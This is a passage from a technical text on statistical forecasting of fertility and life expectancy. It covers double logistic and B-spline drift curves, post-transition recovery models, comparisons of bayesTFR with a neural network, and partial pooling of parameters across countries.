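| 2 | 5.90 | 0.15 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 5.75 | 0.25 | 5.50 |
| 4 | 5.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 0.90 | 4.10 |
| 6 | 4.10 | 0.99 | 3.11 |
| 7 | 3.11 | 0.93 | 2.18 |
| 8 | 2.18 | 0.45 | 1.73 |
| 9 | 1.73 | 0.18 | 1.55 |
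| 10 | 1.55 | 0.11 | 1.44 |

Fertility falls by one child in the first 20 years and by nearly three in the next 15. A constant drift equal to the average over the first seven periods would take fertility to zero after 55 years.

The curve also affects whether the effect of a shock grows or shrinks. Suppose a shock lowers fertility from 5.90 to 5.60 at the end of period 1. The expected fall in period 2 is then 0.39 instead of 0.15, so the gap between the paths with and without the shock grows from 0.30 to 0.54. If the same shock occurs at 2.18, the next expected fall is 0.25 instead of 0.45, and the gap shrinks to 0.10. The gap stays the same size only on the flat middle part of the curve.

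Alkema and colleagues found large differences between countries in the maximum pace of fertility decline. Thailand's fitted curve peaked at a fall of about one child per woman over five years, and India's at about 0.4. For Mozambique, where the decline had only recently begun, the 95% interval for the peak ran from about 0.3 to 0.8. The UN's older preset curves didn't cover this range. They also peaked at a TFR of about 5, whereas the average curve across countries peaked soon after the decline began.

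The forecaster also needs a rule for which steps the curve should describe. Alkema and colleagues look for the most recent local peak that lies within half a child of the country's highest TFR. If this peak is above 5.5, the decline starts there and $U$ equals the TFR at that point. If it is lower, the decline probably began before the data do, and the model estimates $U$. They rejected the common rule of dating the start from a 5% drop because it would date Mozambique's decline from 1995–2000, well after fertility there had begun to fall. Steps after the decline has ended need a separate model. The drift is set to zero wherever the TFR is 1 or lower.

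### The life expectancy version

For life expectancy, the expected five-year gain at level $x$ is

$$g(x) = \frac{k}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{2\ln 9}{\Delta_2}(x-m_1)\right)} - \frac{k-z}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{2\ln 9}{\Delta_4}(x-m_2)\right)}$$

with midpoints $m_1=\Delta_1+\Delta_2/2$ and $m_2=\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\Delta_3+\Delta_4/2$. The sixth parameter, $z$, is the main difference from the fertility curve. As life expectancy rises, both fractions approach their full heights and the gain settles at $k-(k-z)=z$. Raftery and colleagues estimated an average of 0.84 years per five years for $z$, with an upper limit of 1.15 for any country.

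The UN's earlier medium-pace curve has widths of 15.77, 40.97, 0.21 and 19.82 years, with $k=2.93$ and $z=0.40$. It gives these expected gains:

| Life expectancy | 40 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over five years | 1.75 | 2.33 | 2.41 | 2.26 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The fastest gain is 2.41 years, well below $k$, because the middle width is only 0.21 years and the two S-curves overlap. Setting $k$ from the fastest gain in a plot would therefore make it too low.

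The numbering of the widths can also cause mistakes. Both formulas number the widths in the order in which countries pass through the levels, so $\Delta_1$ lies at the top of the scale for fertility and at the bottom for life expectancy. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) compares the source code of bayesTFR with that of bayesLife, the matching package for life expectancy, and finds that they use different formulas and opposite numbering, apparently without documentation. Anyone adapting one package to a new indicator should first calculate a few values by hand and compare them with the program's output.

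### Shocks that vary with the level

Both models also let the size of the shock depend on the level. For fertility, Alkema and colleagues found that departures from the curve varied most at a TFR of about 4 to 5. Ševčíková, Alkema and Raftery (2011), in *bayesTFR*, give the formula:

$$\sigma(x) = \begin{cases} c\,[\sigma_0 - a(x-S)] & \text{if } x \ge S \\ c\,[\sigma_0 - b(S-x)] & \text{if } x < S \end{cases}$$

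The standard deviation is largest, at $\sigma_0$, when the TFR is $S$, and falls linearly on either side, at rate $a$ above $S$ and rate $b$ below it. The factor $c$ is 1 from 1975 onwards and allows for larger departures in earlier periods. With invented values of $\sigma_0=0.25$, $S=4.5$, $a=0.04$ and $b=0.06$, the standard deviation is 0.19 at a TFR of 6 and 0.10 at a TFR of 2. A single standard deviation for all levels would make the intervals too wide for countries near the end of the decline and too narrow for those in the middle.

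Departures from the curve have their own mean and standard deviation in the first period of the decline. They tended to be positive in that period, so fertility fell less than the curve predicted.

To find how the size of the shocks varies with life expectancy, Raftery and colleagues first fitted the model with the same shock variance at every level. They then plotted the absolute residuals against life expectancy and drew a smooth curve $f(x)$ through them. In the final model the standard deviation of the shocks is $\omega f(x)$, with $\omega$ estimated alongside the other parameters. The residuals shrink as life expectancy rises. Measurement error probably explains part of this pattern, because the model treats the UN's estimates as exact and the least reliable data tend to come from countries with low life expectancy. A forecaster who adds an error layer should therefore estimate the pattern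 again, or the model may count the same scatter as both error and shock.

### From five-year to yearly steps

Five-year steps hide movements within each period, and the UN wanted yearly figures. Part of the conversion is just dividing $d$ by five. The widths of the curve stay the same because they are ranges of TFR. With $d=0.2$, five yearly steps take the invented country from 6.00 to 5.88, while a single five-year step takes it to 5.90. The results differ slightly because the yearly model updates the drift as fertility falls.

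Independent shocks would shrink by a factor of $\sqrt5$ instead of 5, because their variances add. Liu and colleagues therefore divided the lower limit for $\sigma_0$ by $\sqrt5$, but they kept the upper limit at 0.6 in case yearly shocks were correlated. The yearly shocks were indeed correlated, at the 0.7 mentioned earlier.

The yearly model therefore gained an autoregressive term. If $r_t = x_{t+1}-x_t-g(x_t)$ is the departure in year $t$, then

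$$r_{t+1} = \phi\, r_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The fraction $\phi$ is the same for all countries. In a short example run, Liu and colleagues estimated it at 0.70, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.75, and $\sigma_0$ at 0.056.

With these values, yearly departures have a standard deviation of $0.056/\sqrt{1-0.7^2}=0.078$. If they were independent, their total over five years would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt5\times0.078=0.18$. With the carry-over it is 0.31, so a yearly model without the carry-over term would give intervals that are much too narrow.

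The term also affects the central forecast. If fertility fell by 0.10 children more than the curve predicted in the last year of data, the expected extra falls in the following years are 0.07, 0.049, 0.034 and so on, a total of 0.23. A single faulty figure at the end of the series can therefore shift the whole forecast if the model treats it as exact.

After ten years, only 3% of a departure is left. Ciganda and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a neural network trained on yearly fertility histories. When they replaced each country's recent path with a flat line at its latest value, the forecast error rose by about 10% in the first two years and hardly at all by year 15. Recent momentum therefore matters mostly for near-term forecasts, while longer ones depend more on the current level.

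### A single logistic curve for contraceptive use

Indicators that rise from near zero towards a ceiling often need only one S-curve over time. The Family Planning Estimation Model, for example, rests on logistic growth in the share of women who use contraception. If $x$ is the share, $\lambda$ the ceiling and $\omega$ the pace, the yearly increase is

$$\omega x\left(1-\frac{x}{\lambda}\right)$$

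With $\lambda=0.8$ and $\omega=0.15$, the share rises by 1.3 percentage points a year at 10%, 3 points at 40% and 1.3 points at 70%. The steps are small, then large, then small, as in the double logistic curve, but this curve has only two parameters.

The random walk for contraceptive use works on the logit scale. Dividing the increase by $x(1-x)$ gives the approximate step on that scale:

$$g(x) = \frac{\omega(\lambda-x)}{\lambda(1-x)}$$

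With the same values, the step is 0.146 at a share of 10%, 0.125 at 40% and 0.063 at 70%, and it can only shrink as use rises. The share also has to grow fastest exactly halfway to the ceiling. The formula therefore cannot represent a country whose progress stalls and then resumes, or one that climbs quickly and then slows over a long period, so the random shocks have to account for any such pattern.

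### The B-spline curve

Susmann and Alkema, two of the researchers behind the review of demographic models discussed earlier, replaced the formula with a B-spline. This is a smooth curve built from overlapping humps:

$$g(x) = \sum_j w_{c,j}\,B_j(x)$$

Each hump $B_j$ consists of pieces of parabolas joined at points called knots, and is zero outside a limited range of levels. The weight $w_{c,j}$ sets the height of hump $j$ for country $c$. Changing one weight alters the curve only near that hump. The model partially pools the weights, as bayesTFR does with the parameters of the double logistic.

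For fertility, the knots divide the range between a TFR of 1 and the country's starting level. With four knots and a starting level of 6, they lie at about 1, 2.7, 4.3 and 6. The end weights are zero, so the expected change shrinks to zero at both ends of the range. Every other weight is between −0.01 and −2.5 children per five years, so the expected change between the ends is always a decline. Within these bounds the data determine the curve's shape, and the decline can have two fast stretches with a slow one between them.

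In Kenya, growth in modern contraceptive use slowed around 2000 and then recovered, and the fitted B-spline curve has two peaks. In Rwanda, use rose sharply from about 2005. The B-spline model attributed more of this rise to drift and less to shocks than the logistic model did, although their estimates of past use were almost the same.

A curve that depends only on level attributes a slowdown in the 1990s to the level the country had reached rather than to the period. Pooling can then pass the dip on to neighbouring countries, and the model will forecast a stall for a country that reaches the same level decades later. If several countries slowed in the same years at different levels, the curve should depend on time as well as level.

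### How the B-spline performed against bayesTFR

Susmann and Alkema hid all fertility data after a cutoff, fitted both models to the rest and compared each country's most recent hidden value with the forecasts. They used five-year UN estimates and treated them as exact. The results below are for the four-knot version. Errors and widths are in children per woman.

| Cutoff | Median absolute error, B-spline | Median absolute error, bayesTFR | Inside 80% interval, B-spline | Inside 80% interval, bayesTFR | Interval width, B-spline | Interval width, bayesTFR |
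|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.214 | 0.247 | 85.1% | 84.5% | 1.16 | 0.98 |
| 2008 | 0.121 | 0.111 | 87.6% | 87.6% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 2013 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The B-spline did better on the longest forecasts and bayesTFR on the shortest. Over one or two steps, a country cannot move far along its curve, so a more accurate shape helps little and the extra parameters mainly add noise. Over several steps, errors in the curve build up.

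At the 2003 cutoff, bayesTFR's median forecast was 0.15 children too low, compared with 0.09 for the B-spline. In Africa, the median absolute error was 0.36 for bayesTFR and 0.29 for the B-spline. About 10% of outcomes should lie above an 80% interval, but 19.3% of African outcomes (11 of 57 countries) lay above bayesTFR's. For the B-spline it was 12.3% (7 countries), a difference of only four countries. The B-spline was less accurate than bayesTFR in Asia and Latin America at the same cutoff, and in Africa at the 2013 cutoff.

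Besides using a different curve, the B-spline version used the same shock size at every level, while in bayesTFR the size varies by level. This probably explains some of the extra width of the B-spline's intervals. In Europe, at the 2003 cutoff, its 80% intervals contained all 11 outcomes and were 0.92 wide, against 0.67 for bayesTFR. A B-spline curve with level-dependent shocks would be a fairer test of the curve's shape alone.

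The number of knots matters most when there are few of them. With two knots, one at each end of the range, the curve has little freedom, and the median absolute error for the 2003 cutoff was 0.308. It fell to 0.210 with three knots, 0.214 with four and 0.216 with five, then rose to 0.243 with seven. For the 2008 cutoff, five knots did best, with an error of 0.100, and beat bayesTFR. Susmann and Alkema chose four after seeing these results, which gives the B-spline a small advantage in the comparison. The main pattern doesn't depend on that choice, since three, four and five knots all beat bayesTFR at the 2003 cutoff and all lost to it at the 2013 cutoff.

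For contraceptive use, the flexible B-spline curve reduced bias but not typical error. Both models forecast too much use. With a 2010 cutoff, the median forecast was 1.5 percentage points too high for the B-spline and 3.2 for the logistic model. The median absolute errors with that cutoff were 4.6 points for the B-spline and 4.5 for the logistic model, and with a 2015 cutoff they were 3.7 and 3.3.

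### When to use a formula and when to let the data decide

A fixed formula suits an indicator whose path is well established and whose series are short. The double logistic has five parameters per country, each with a meaning that a demographer can check. If a fitted curve for India implied a peak fall of two children per woman in five years, the analyst would know at once that something was wrong. B-spline weights are harder to judge. A formula also suits forecasts of only one or two steps ahead.

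A flexible curve is more useful for long forecasts and for new indicators whose shape nobody has studied closely. Ciganda and colleagues provide further evidence with a pooled nonlinear regression, which had a typical percentage error 0.6 points lower than bayesTFR's and matched a neural network on point forecasts. But the clearest gain in point accuracy came in countries where fertility was already below 1.5. There, bayesTFR's forecasts depend mostly on the model for fertility after the decline, which is chosen separately from the curve. Countries with a TFR of 2.1 or more are a better test of the double logistic curve, and among them the neural network had better intervals than bayesTFR but no clear advantage in point accuracy.

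Neither approach adds evidence about levels that few countries have reached. There, a formula extends the shape fitted to the other levels, so its intervals may be too narrow. A B-spline depends on its end constraints and on how much the weights vary between countries. Its intervals will usually be wider, which better reflects the uncertainty if nobody knows the shape.

A forecaster can fit the formula first and plot the residuals against the level for all countries together. If they scatter evenly around zero at every level, the formula is adequate. If they are mostly positive in one part of the range and negative in another, the formula has the wrong shape, and a B-spline with three to five knots is a reasonable next model. The forecaster should also plot the residuals against the calendar year. Positive residuals in the same decade across many countries suggest an event in that decade,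 and adding knots would only build that event into the curve.

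## Deciding what happens after the fitted curve levels off

The double logistic curve can slow a decline in fertility but never reverse it, because its expected change is negative at every TFR above 1. The invented country in the last section reached a TFR of 1.44 after 50 years. If its forecast kept following the curve, its TFR would fall to about 1.18 after another 20 years and to about 1.0 after 45, where the expected decline stops. South Korean fertility has fallen that far, but in much of Europe fertility rose again after reaching a low. Demographers therefore switch to a separate post-transition model once a country's decline has ended.

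Italy's fertility decline had ended by 2010, so the post-transition model produced its entire forecast to 2100. For India, the same model takes over late in the century. Nearly every country supplies data on the decline, but the first post-transition model, published by Alkema and colleagues in 2011, was based on 52 five-year steps from 20 countries. Life expectancy needs no such model because its curve settles at a steady gain, whose assumed size is the parameter $z$.

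### A pull towards 2.1

Alkema and colleagues used a first-order autoregressive process, a series that keeps a fixed fraction of its distance from a long-run level and adds a random shock:

$$x_{t+1} = \mu + \rho\,(x_t-\mu) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The long-run level is $\mu$, and $\rho$ is the fraction of the gap that remains after five years. Written as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + (1-\rho)(\mu-x_t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

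this is again a series with a drift that depends on the level, but the drift curve is now a straight line that crosses zero at $\mu$. Fertility tends to rise below that point and fall above it.

They set $\mu$ to 2.1, roughly the number of children per woman at which a generation replaces itself, as Ronald Lee and Shripad Tuljapurkar had proposed for the United States in 1994. They estimated the other two parameters by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable, and got $\rho=0.906$ and $\sigma=0.09$.

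Italy's total fertility rate was 1.38 in 2005–2010, 0.72 below the long-run level of 2.1. The process is expected to close 9.4% of the remaining gap every five years, so the first expected rise is 0.07 and half of any gap closes in about 35 years. After eight steps the gap is $0.72\times0.906^8=0.33$, which puts fertility at 1.77 in 2045–2050. After 18 steps, in 2095–2100, fertility is 1.98. The published medians, which come from simulation, are 1.76 and 1.97.

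The shocks determine how far fertility strays from 2.1 in the long run. Each step multiplies the existing deviation by $\rho$, and so its variance by $\rho^2$, and then adds a new shock with variance $\sigma^2$. In the long run the variance $V$ no longer changes from one step to the next, so

$$V = \rho^2V+\sigma^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\rho^2}=\frac{0.0081}{1-0.821}=0.045$$

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.213. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.27, either side of the centre, so it runs from 1.83 to 2.37.

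This interval is calculated as if all three numbers were known, and it is the same for every country. With so few data, $\rho$ could easily be somewhat different. At 0.95, the interval would run from 1.73 to 2.47, and half of any gap would take nearly 70 years to close. In their 2014 paper, Raftery and colleagues refitted the process to 54 steps from 21 countries and got 0.89 and 0.10, which imply an interval of 1.82 to 2.38. The similar result is not independent confirmation, because the two datasets are almost the same.

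The level of 2.1 is the least supported of the three numbers, because nobody estimated it. The data showed larger rises at lower fertility, and a flexible smooth curve fitted to them nearly matched the straight line. But of the 20 countries, only the United States had climbed all the way back to replacement level, from about 1.75 in the mid-1970s.

### Which countries have finished the decline

In past data, Alkema and colleagues treat a country's decline as finished once its TFR has risen in two consecutive five-year steps while staying below 2. The post-transition phase starts at the middle value, so a country with values of 1.60, 1.65 and 1.72 enters it at 1.65. If the last value were 1.63 instead, the model would still classify the country as in decline, however long its fertility had been low. Of the 20 countries that met the rule by 2010, 18 were in Europe and the others were the United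 States and Singapore. Japan and South Korea didn't qualify.

The rule selects countries by the behaviour that the model is supposed to predict. Each country's first step after the start of the phase is a rise by definition, so at least 20 of the 52 steps had to be rises. The sample also excludes countries that fell to a low level and stayed there. An estimate from it will therefore tend to exaggerate recovery. The rule also never moves a country back out of the phase. If fertility later falls again, as it did in the United States, the model treats the fall as a run of negative shocks and still forecasts a return towards the long-run level.

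A simulated trajectory instead enters the post-transition phase the first time its TFR rises after falling to or below $\Delta_4$, the level at which the decline has slowed to a tenth of $d$. The invented country has a $\Delta_4$ of 1.5 and a TFR of 1.44, so it already meets the first condition. Its TFR is expected to fall by 0.085 over the next five years. With the shock sizes from the last section, which have a standard deviation of about 0.07 at this level, it has about a 10% chance of rising instead. In most trajectories, fertility therefore keeps falling for some time before a single large upward shock turns the decline into a recovery.

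A country's phase strongly affects the width of its forecast interval. In the 2011 forecasts for 2045–2050, Italy's 80% interval for fertility was 0.50 wide (1.52 to 2.02) and China's was 0.95 wide (1.08 to 2.03), although both countries were below replacement level. The UN figures for China showed a steep fall and then 15 years at about 1.77. Because fertility had not risen twice in a row, China was still in the decline phase, where the next step can be a large fall. Keeping China in that phase turned out to be useful, since several demographers already thought its actual fertility was about 1.5.

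### A long-run level for each country

The revised model, which the UN adopted for its 2012 edition, gives each country its own long-run level and its own speed of return:

$$x_{c,t+1} = \mu_c + \rho_c\,(x_{c,t}-\mu_c)+\varepsilon_{c,t}, \qquad \mu_c \sim N(\bar\mu,\sigma_\mu^2)$$

The levels $\mu_c$ come from a world distribution whose centre $\bar\mu$ the model estimates, with a prior that caps it at 2.1. This is the same partial pooling as for the decline curve. A country with many post-transition steps gets a level close to what its own history suggests. A country still in decline has no such steps, so each of its trajectories draws a level from the world distribution.

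The choice of long-run level can matter more than all the shocks together. With a level of 1.7 instead of 2.1 and everything else unchanged, Italy's TFR in 2095–2100 would be 1.65 instead of 1.98. That difference of 0.33 is larger than the distance from the original median to either end of the 80% interval. Letting the level vary between countries also adds uncertainty. Suppose the world distribution has a centre of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 (invented values). The variances add, so the long-run standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.213^2}=0.29$, and the 80% interval for a country without data of its own runs from 1.43 to 2.17.

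The world distribution still depends on the countries that recovered, because the phase rule determines which data are used. Ciganda and colleagues' main objection to the UN model is that this builds recovery into it.

### The dispute over recovery

The UN's case for recovery comes mostly from Europe. In the 1990s, fertility fell below 1.3 in much of southern, central and eastern Europe, then rose in most of these countries over the following decade. Alkema and colleagues suggested that fertility was so low partly because women were postponing births. If women have the same number of children but the average age at birth rises by 0.15 years every year, the births spread over a longer time and the TFR comes out about 15% too low, so a true level of 1.6 would show up as 1.36. When the postponement stops, the TFR goes back up to 1.6. Alkema and colleagues also cited a 2009 study by Mikko Myrskylä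 and others, which argued that fertility may rise again in the most developed countries.

The timing argument supports a rebound in fertility, but only up to the number of children that women end up having. The UN's current forecasts are also more modest than the old target of 2.1. In countries whose populations have already peaked, the 2024 edition has fertility recovering to an average of 1.4 by 2100. The UN Population Division also accepts that fertility in some of the most populous countries fell faster than it had expected, and it now puts the probability that world population peaks this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

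Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which runs the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) project, forecast fertility from its presumed causes. Their model uses women's education, the share of the need for contraception that is met, deaths before age five and population density. Since education and access to contraception are likely to keep improving, the model forecasts a steeper and longer decline. This approach can predict a fall that has no precedent in a country's own history. But it also requires forecasts of the causes, and it assumes that fertility will respond to them as it did in the past. The demographers Stuart Gietel-Basten and Tomáš Sobotka criticized the institute's earlier projections on these grounds and for their baseline data and treatment of fertility after the decline.

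The Wittgenstein Centre for Demography and Global Human Capital, in Vienna, uses panels of demographers rather than automatic extrapolation to judge where fertility will settle in the long run. Its population model follows people by level of education, so a more educated generation changes the forecast. Expert panels can use knowledge that no past series contains, such as what is happening to marriage in East Asia. But their judgements are harder to test than an extrapolation, because nobody can rerun a panel with only the knowledge available in, say, 1995.

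Ciganda and colleagues compare the three groups' central forecasts for the end of the century.

| Forecast | What sets fertility after the decline | World TFR around 2100 | World population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 2024 edition | Pull towards a country's estimated long-run level | About 1.8 | 10.2 billion |
| Wittgenstein Centre | Panels of experts | About 1.7 | 9.9 billion |
| GBD | Education, contraception, child mortality, density | 1.59 | – |

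A TFR of 1.59 means about 12% fewer births per generation than a TFR of 1.8. According to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), a Chinese news report on their paper, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick found a downward trend in fertility in 219 countries and territories and no clear sign of lasting stabilization in any. They expect world population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, whereas the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

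Ciganda and colleagues, whose team now includes Myrskylä, re-examined the European record. By 2006, 55 countries and territories had fallen below a TFR of 1.5. In 40 of them, fertility later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point. But 32 of those 40 have since dropped below 1.5 again, and more than half of the 55 are now at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006. This is strong evidence against a lasting return to replacement level, but weaker evidence against the UN's present forecasts, because many of the countries have returned to about 1.4.

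### A neural network without a recovery phase

Ciganda and colleagues then asked what a model would predict without built-in assumptions about phases or long-run levels. Their neural network, NeuralTFR, takes twelve years of a country's fertility levels and yearly changes and condenses them into 16 numbers. It then forecasts one year at a time, using each median forecast as an input for the next year, and produces a median with 80% and 95% intervals. The researchers trained it on the pooled histories of 230 countries and territories, and its inputs don't identify the country.

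They also fitted a much simpler model, the pooled spline regression from the last section. It predicts future fertility from the current level and the three latest yearly changes, using straight-line pieces that can change slope at nine points. They compared both models with bayesTFR on 144 populations, using 15-year forecasts from 1995, 2000 and 2006. They measured error as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, as a percentage of their average, so a forecast of 1.6 for an outcome of 1.4 has an error of 13.3%.

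| Model | Median error | TFR at which the forecast change turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralTFR | 8.37% | 1.42 |
| Spline regression | 8.30% | 1.53 |
| bayesTFR | 8.96% | 1.66 |
| Observed | – | About 1.5 |

Overall, the three models are about equally accurate. NeuralTFR beat bayesTFR in 52% of populations, and the average gap between them could be due to chance. The network's complexity added little point accuracy beyond what pooling and a bent line already provide.

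The more important difference is in the last column, which gives the fertility level below which a model forecasts rises on average and above which it forecasts falls. Fertility mostly kept falling in populations between 1.5 and 1.66, where bayesTFR forecast small rises. The observed figure is approximate because the researchers interpolated between bands of fertility, averaging 30 to 85 cases in each.

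Among populations that started with a TFR between 1.5 and 2.1, 19.6% of outcomes fell below bayesTFR's 80% intervals, about twice the expected 10%. In the last five years of the forecasts, the intervals contained only about 63% of this group's outcomes. For populations that started below 1.5, bayesTFR's forecasts were on average 0.08 children too high, and 0.12 too high in the last five years. One would expect errors in this direction from a recovery model fitted to countries that had recovered.

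Fertility did recover from very low levels in Romania, Germany and Slovenia, and bayesTFR captured more of the rise than the network did. The timing of the test favoured forecasts of recovery, because several of the rises peaked in 2015 or 2021, just as the forecasts from 2000 and 2006 ended. The rise has since reversed in 11 of the 15 populations where it had made bayesTFR the more accurate model.

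No model predicted the fall in fertility in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea after 2006. All four had a TFR below 1.2 that year, and bayesTFR, the network and the spline all forecast increases. People there married later or not at all, and few had children outside marriage, so the European pattern of delaying births and then catching up didn't apply. The network had learned to forecast a recovery from the same European histories as bayesTFR, though a weaker one.

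#### How fair the test was to bayesTFR

The researchers ran bayesTFR without its measurement-error layer. Where several sources gave a figure for the same country and year, they took the median, and bayesTFR treated the resulting series as exact. About two-thirds of the underlying figures were indirect estimates, the kind with the largest errors in the Nigerian example. Errors in such a series look like shocks, and two false rises in a row could move a country into the post-transition phase too early. The 8.96% therefore applies to this way of running the package, not to the UN's official forecasts, which use the error layer.

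The missing layer probably matters most for high-fertility countries with poor records. It is less likely to explain the errors at TFRs below 2.1, where most countries have good birth registers and the early starting dates may matter more. By 1995, only 34 populations had ever reported a TFR below 1.5, so bayesTFR had few post-transition histories for estimating its long-run levels. A version fitted today has many more, including some of the reversals.

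Ciganda and colleagues acknowledge that the spline has an advantage of its own, because they developed it after studying the network's historical forecasts, so the test periods weren't entirely independent of its design. Its intervals also depended on a smoothing step that ties each forecast year to its neighbours. For populations that started below 1.5, its 80% intervals contained 79.6% of outcomes in years 11 to 15 with smoothing and 61.8% without it.

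### What the models forecast for 2038

The disagreement visibly affects forecasts within 15 years. Ciganda and colleagues fitted their two models to data up to 2023 and compared the results with the published UN and GBD forecasts for 130 countries and territories. The average in the last row is weighted by 2023 population.

| | Reported, 2023 | NeuralTFR, 2038 | Spline, 2038 | UN, 2038 | GBD, 2038 |
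|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations with TFR below 1.5 | 44 | 58 | 50 | 42 | 57 |
| Populations with TFR below 1.3 | 19 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 24 |
| Average TFR | 1.98 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 1.81 | 1.66 |

In the UN forecasts, nine of the 44 lowest-fertility populations climb back above 1.5 children per woman, and seven others drop below it. In NeuralTFR's forecasts, none climb back and fourteen drop below. The GBD forecasts have about as many populations below 1.5 as NeuralTFR's, but twice as many as NeuralTFR's below 1.3.

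The counts exaggerate the difference between the two new models. The difference between 58 and 50 comes entirely from ten populations for which both models forecast a TFR between 1.43 and 1.53. The averages are also not fully comparable, because the GBD series was already lower in 2024, at 1.93 against 1.98 for the UN. That initial difference is about a third of the gap between the averages in 2038.

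NeuralTFR forecasts that fertility below 1.5 will spread but that few populations will be below 1.3. The first forecast is better supported, because many populations have already passed through the range just above 1.5. The second depends on modest recoveries at the lowest fertility levels, and the researchers think this part of the forecast is more likely to prove too high than too low.

The easiest improvement is to estimate the long-run level from every country whose TFR has fallen below a fixed threshold, whether or not it later rose. This removes the selection built into the two-rises rule. The forecaster should then rerun the whole projection with a long-run level a few tenths lower, and publish both results if they differ by more than the intervals suggest. More MCMC draws won't reduce this uncertainty, which comes from the choice of countries and the shape of the process.

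### The missing 2026 edition

The UN usually revises its projections every two years, so a new edition of *World Population Prospects* was due in 2026. None had appeared by 22 October 2026, when the United Nations Population Division's homepage still presented the 2024 edition as its flagship report. *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), a post by the Overpopulation Project, an advocacy group, gives 2027 as the new release date and attributes the delay partly to cuts in aid. The same cuts closed USAID, the American aid agency, and halted the DHS programme that it funded. The programme has since restarted under a scientific association, but future surveys will probably be less frequent. The official forecasts and their long-run levels therefore still date from 2024.

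## Sharing information between countries

The drift curve and the long-run level have separate parameters for each country, and few countries have enough data to estimate their own. The five parameters of the fertility curve must be estimated from at most 11 five-year changes per country, and from only three in countries where the decline began in the early 1990s. Data on contraceptive use are often sparser. *Flexible modeling of demographic transition processes with a Bayesian hierarchical B-splines model* (Susmann and Alkema, 2024) fits the B-spline model to both indicators, and its contraceptive-use dataset has 34 observations for Indonesia but only one for each of 23 areas.

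Susmann and colleagues describe the options as a range. At one end, the forecaster fits each country separately, which assumes that the countries' parameters are unrelated. At the other, all countries share one set of parameters. Partial pooling lies in between, with each country's parameters drawn from a shared world distribution.

Fitting a separate curve to each country fails when a country has few observations, because countless five-parameter curves pass exactly through three points and imply very different futures. But a single curve for all countries would miss real differences between them. The fastest five-year fall in fertility was about 1 child per woman in Thailand and about 0.4 in India, so a shared peak of 0.7 would be wrong by 0.3 in each country, or by 0.9 after three periods near the peak.

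### The weighted average

Take a single parameter $\theta$, such as the fastest five-year fall in fertility. Suppose that its world distribution is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the between-country spread. The country's own data give an estimate $\hat\theta$ with standard error $v$:

$$\theta \sim N(m, \tau^2), \qquad \hat\theta \mid \theta \sim N(\theta, v^2)$$

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the product of the two densities:

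$$p(\theta \mid \hat\theta) \propto \exp\left\{-\frac12\left[\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{\tau^2}+\frac{(\hat\theta-\theta)^2}{v^2}\right]\right\}$$

The terms in the square brackets that contain $\theta$ are

$$\theta^2\left(\frac1{\tau^2}+\frac1{v^2}\right)-2\theta\left(\frac{m}{\tau^2}+\frac{\hat\theta}{v^2}\right).$$

For a normal distribution with mean $M$ and variance $V$, the corresponding terms are $\theta^2/V-2\theta M/V$. Matching the two expressions gives

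$$V=\frac{1}{1/\tau^2+1/v^2}, \qquad M = w\,\hat\theta+(1-w)\,m, \qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v^2}.$$

The weight $w$ on the country's own estimate is close to 1 when that estimate is precise or countries differ widely, and close to 0 when the estimate is imprecise or countries are very similar.

Suppose the world mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation across countries is 0.2. One country's own data give an estimate of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.4. The weight on that estimate is $0.04/(0.04+0.16)=0.2$, so the pooled estimate is $0.2\times1.0+0.8\times0.6=0.68$, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.18. If the standard error were 0.1, the weight would be 0.8, and the pooled estimate would be 0.92 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.09.

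The formula also shows how much pooling helps. The next table gives each method's typical (root mean square) error across many countries drawn from this world distribution.

| Standard error of the country's own estimate | Separate fit | Common value | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Partial pooling is only slightly better than a common value when a country's data are very poor, and only slightly better than a separate fit when they are very good. Its advantage is that the forecaster doesn't have to sort countries into these two groups. These comparisons are averages that hold only if the world distribution is right, and they don't show which method is best for any particular country.

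The model also has to estimate $m$ and $\tau$. Estimates from separate fits vary more than the true values because each includes its own error. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.45 across countries and each has a standard error of 0.4, the standard deviation of the true values is $\sqrt{0.45^2-0.4^2}\approx0.2$. Using 0.45 for $\tau$ would give a country's own estimate a weight of 0.56 instead of 0.2. The full model separates true variation from estimation error during the MCMC run. With few countries, the result can depend heavily on the prior for $\tau$, which the next section covers.

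For fertility, bayesTFR applies the normal distribution to transformed parameters. Alkema and colleagues pool the upper limit $d$ on the five-year fall in the form

$$d^* = \ln\left(\frac{d-0.25}{2.5-d}\right),$$

which keeps $d$ between 0.25 and 2.5 children. They set the top of this range to allow for China, where fertility once fell by about two children in five years. An average on the transformed scale isn't a plain average of the original values. For example, the midpoint between 0.5 and 1.0 is 0.70 instead of 0.75. The model pools the widths $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ as shares of the whole range of the decline, so a country that started at 8 children per woman can inform the shape of the curve for one that started at 6.

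### Thailand, India and Mozambique

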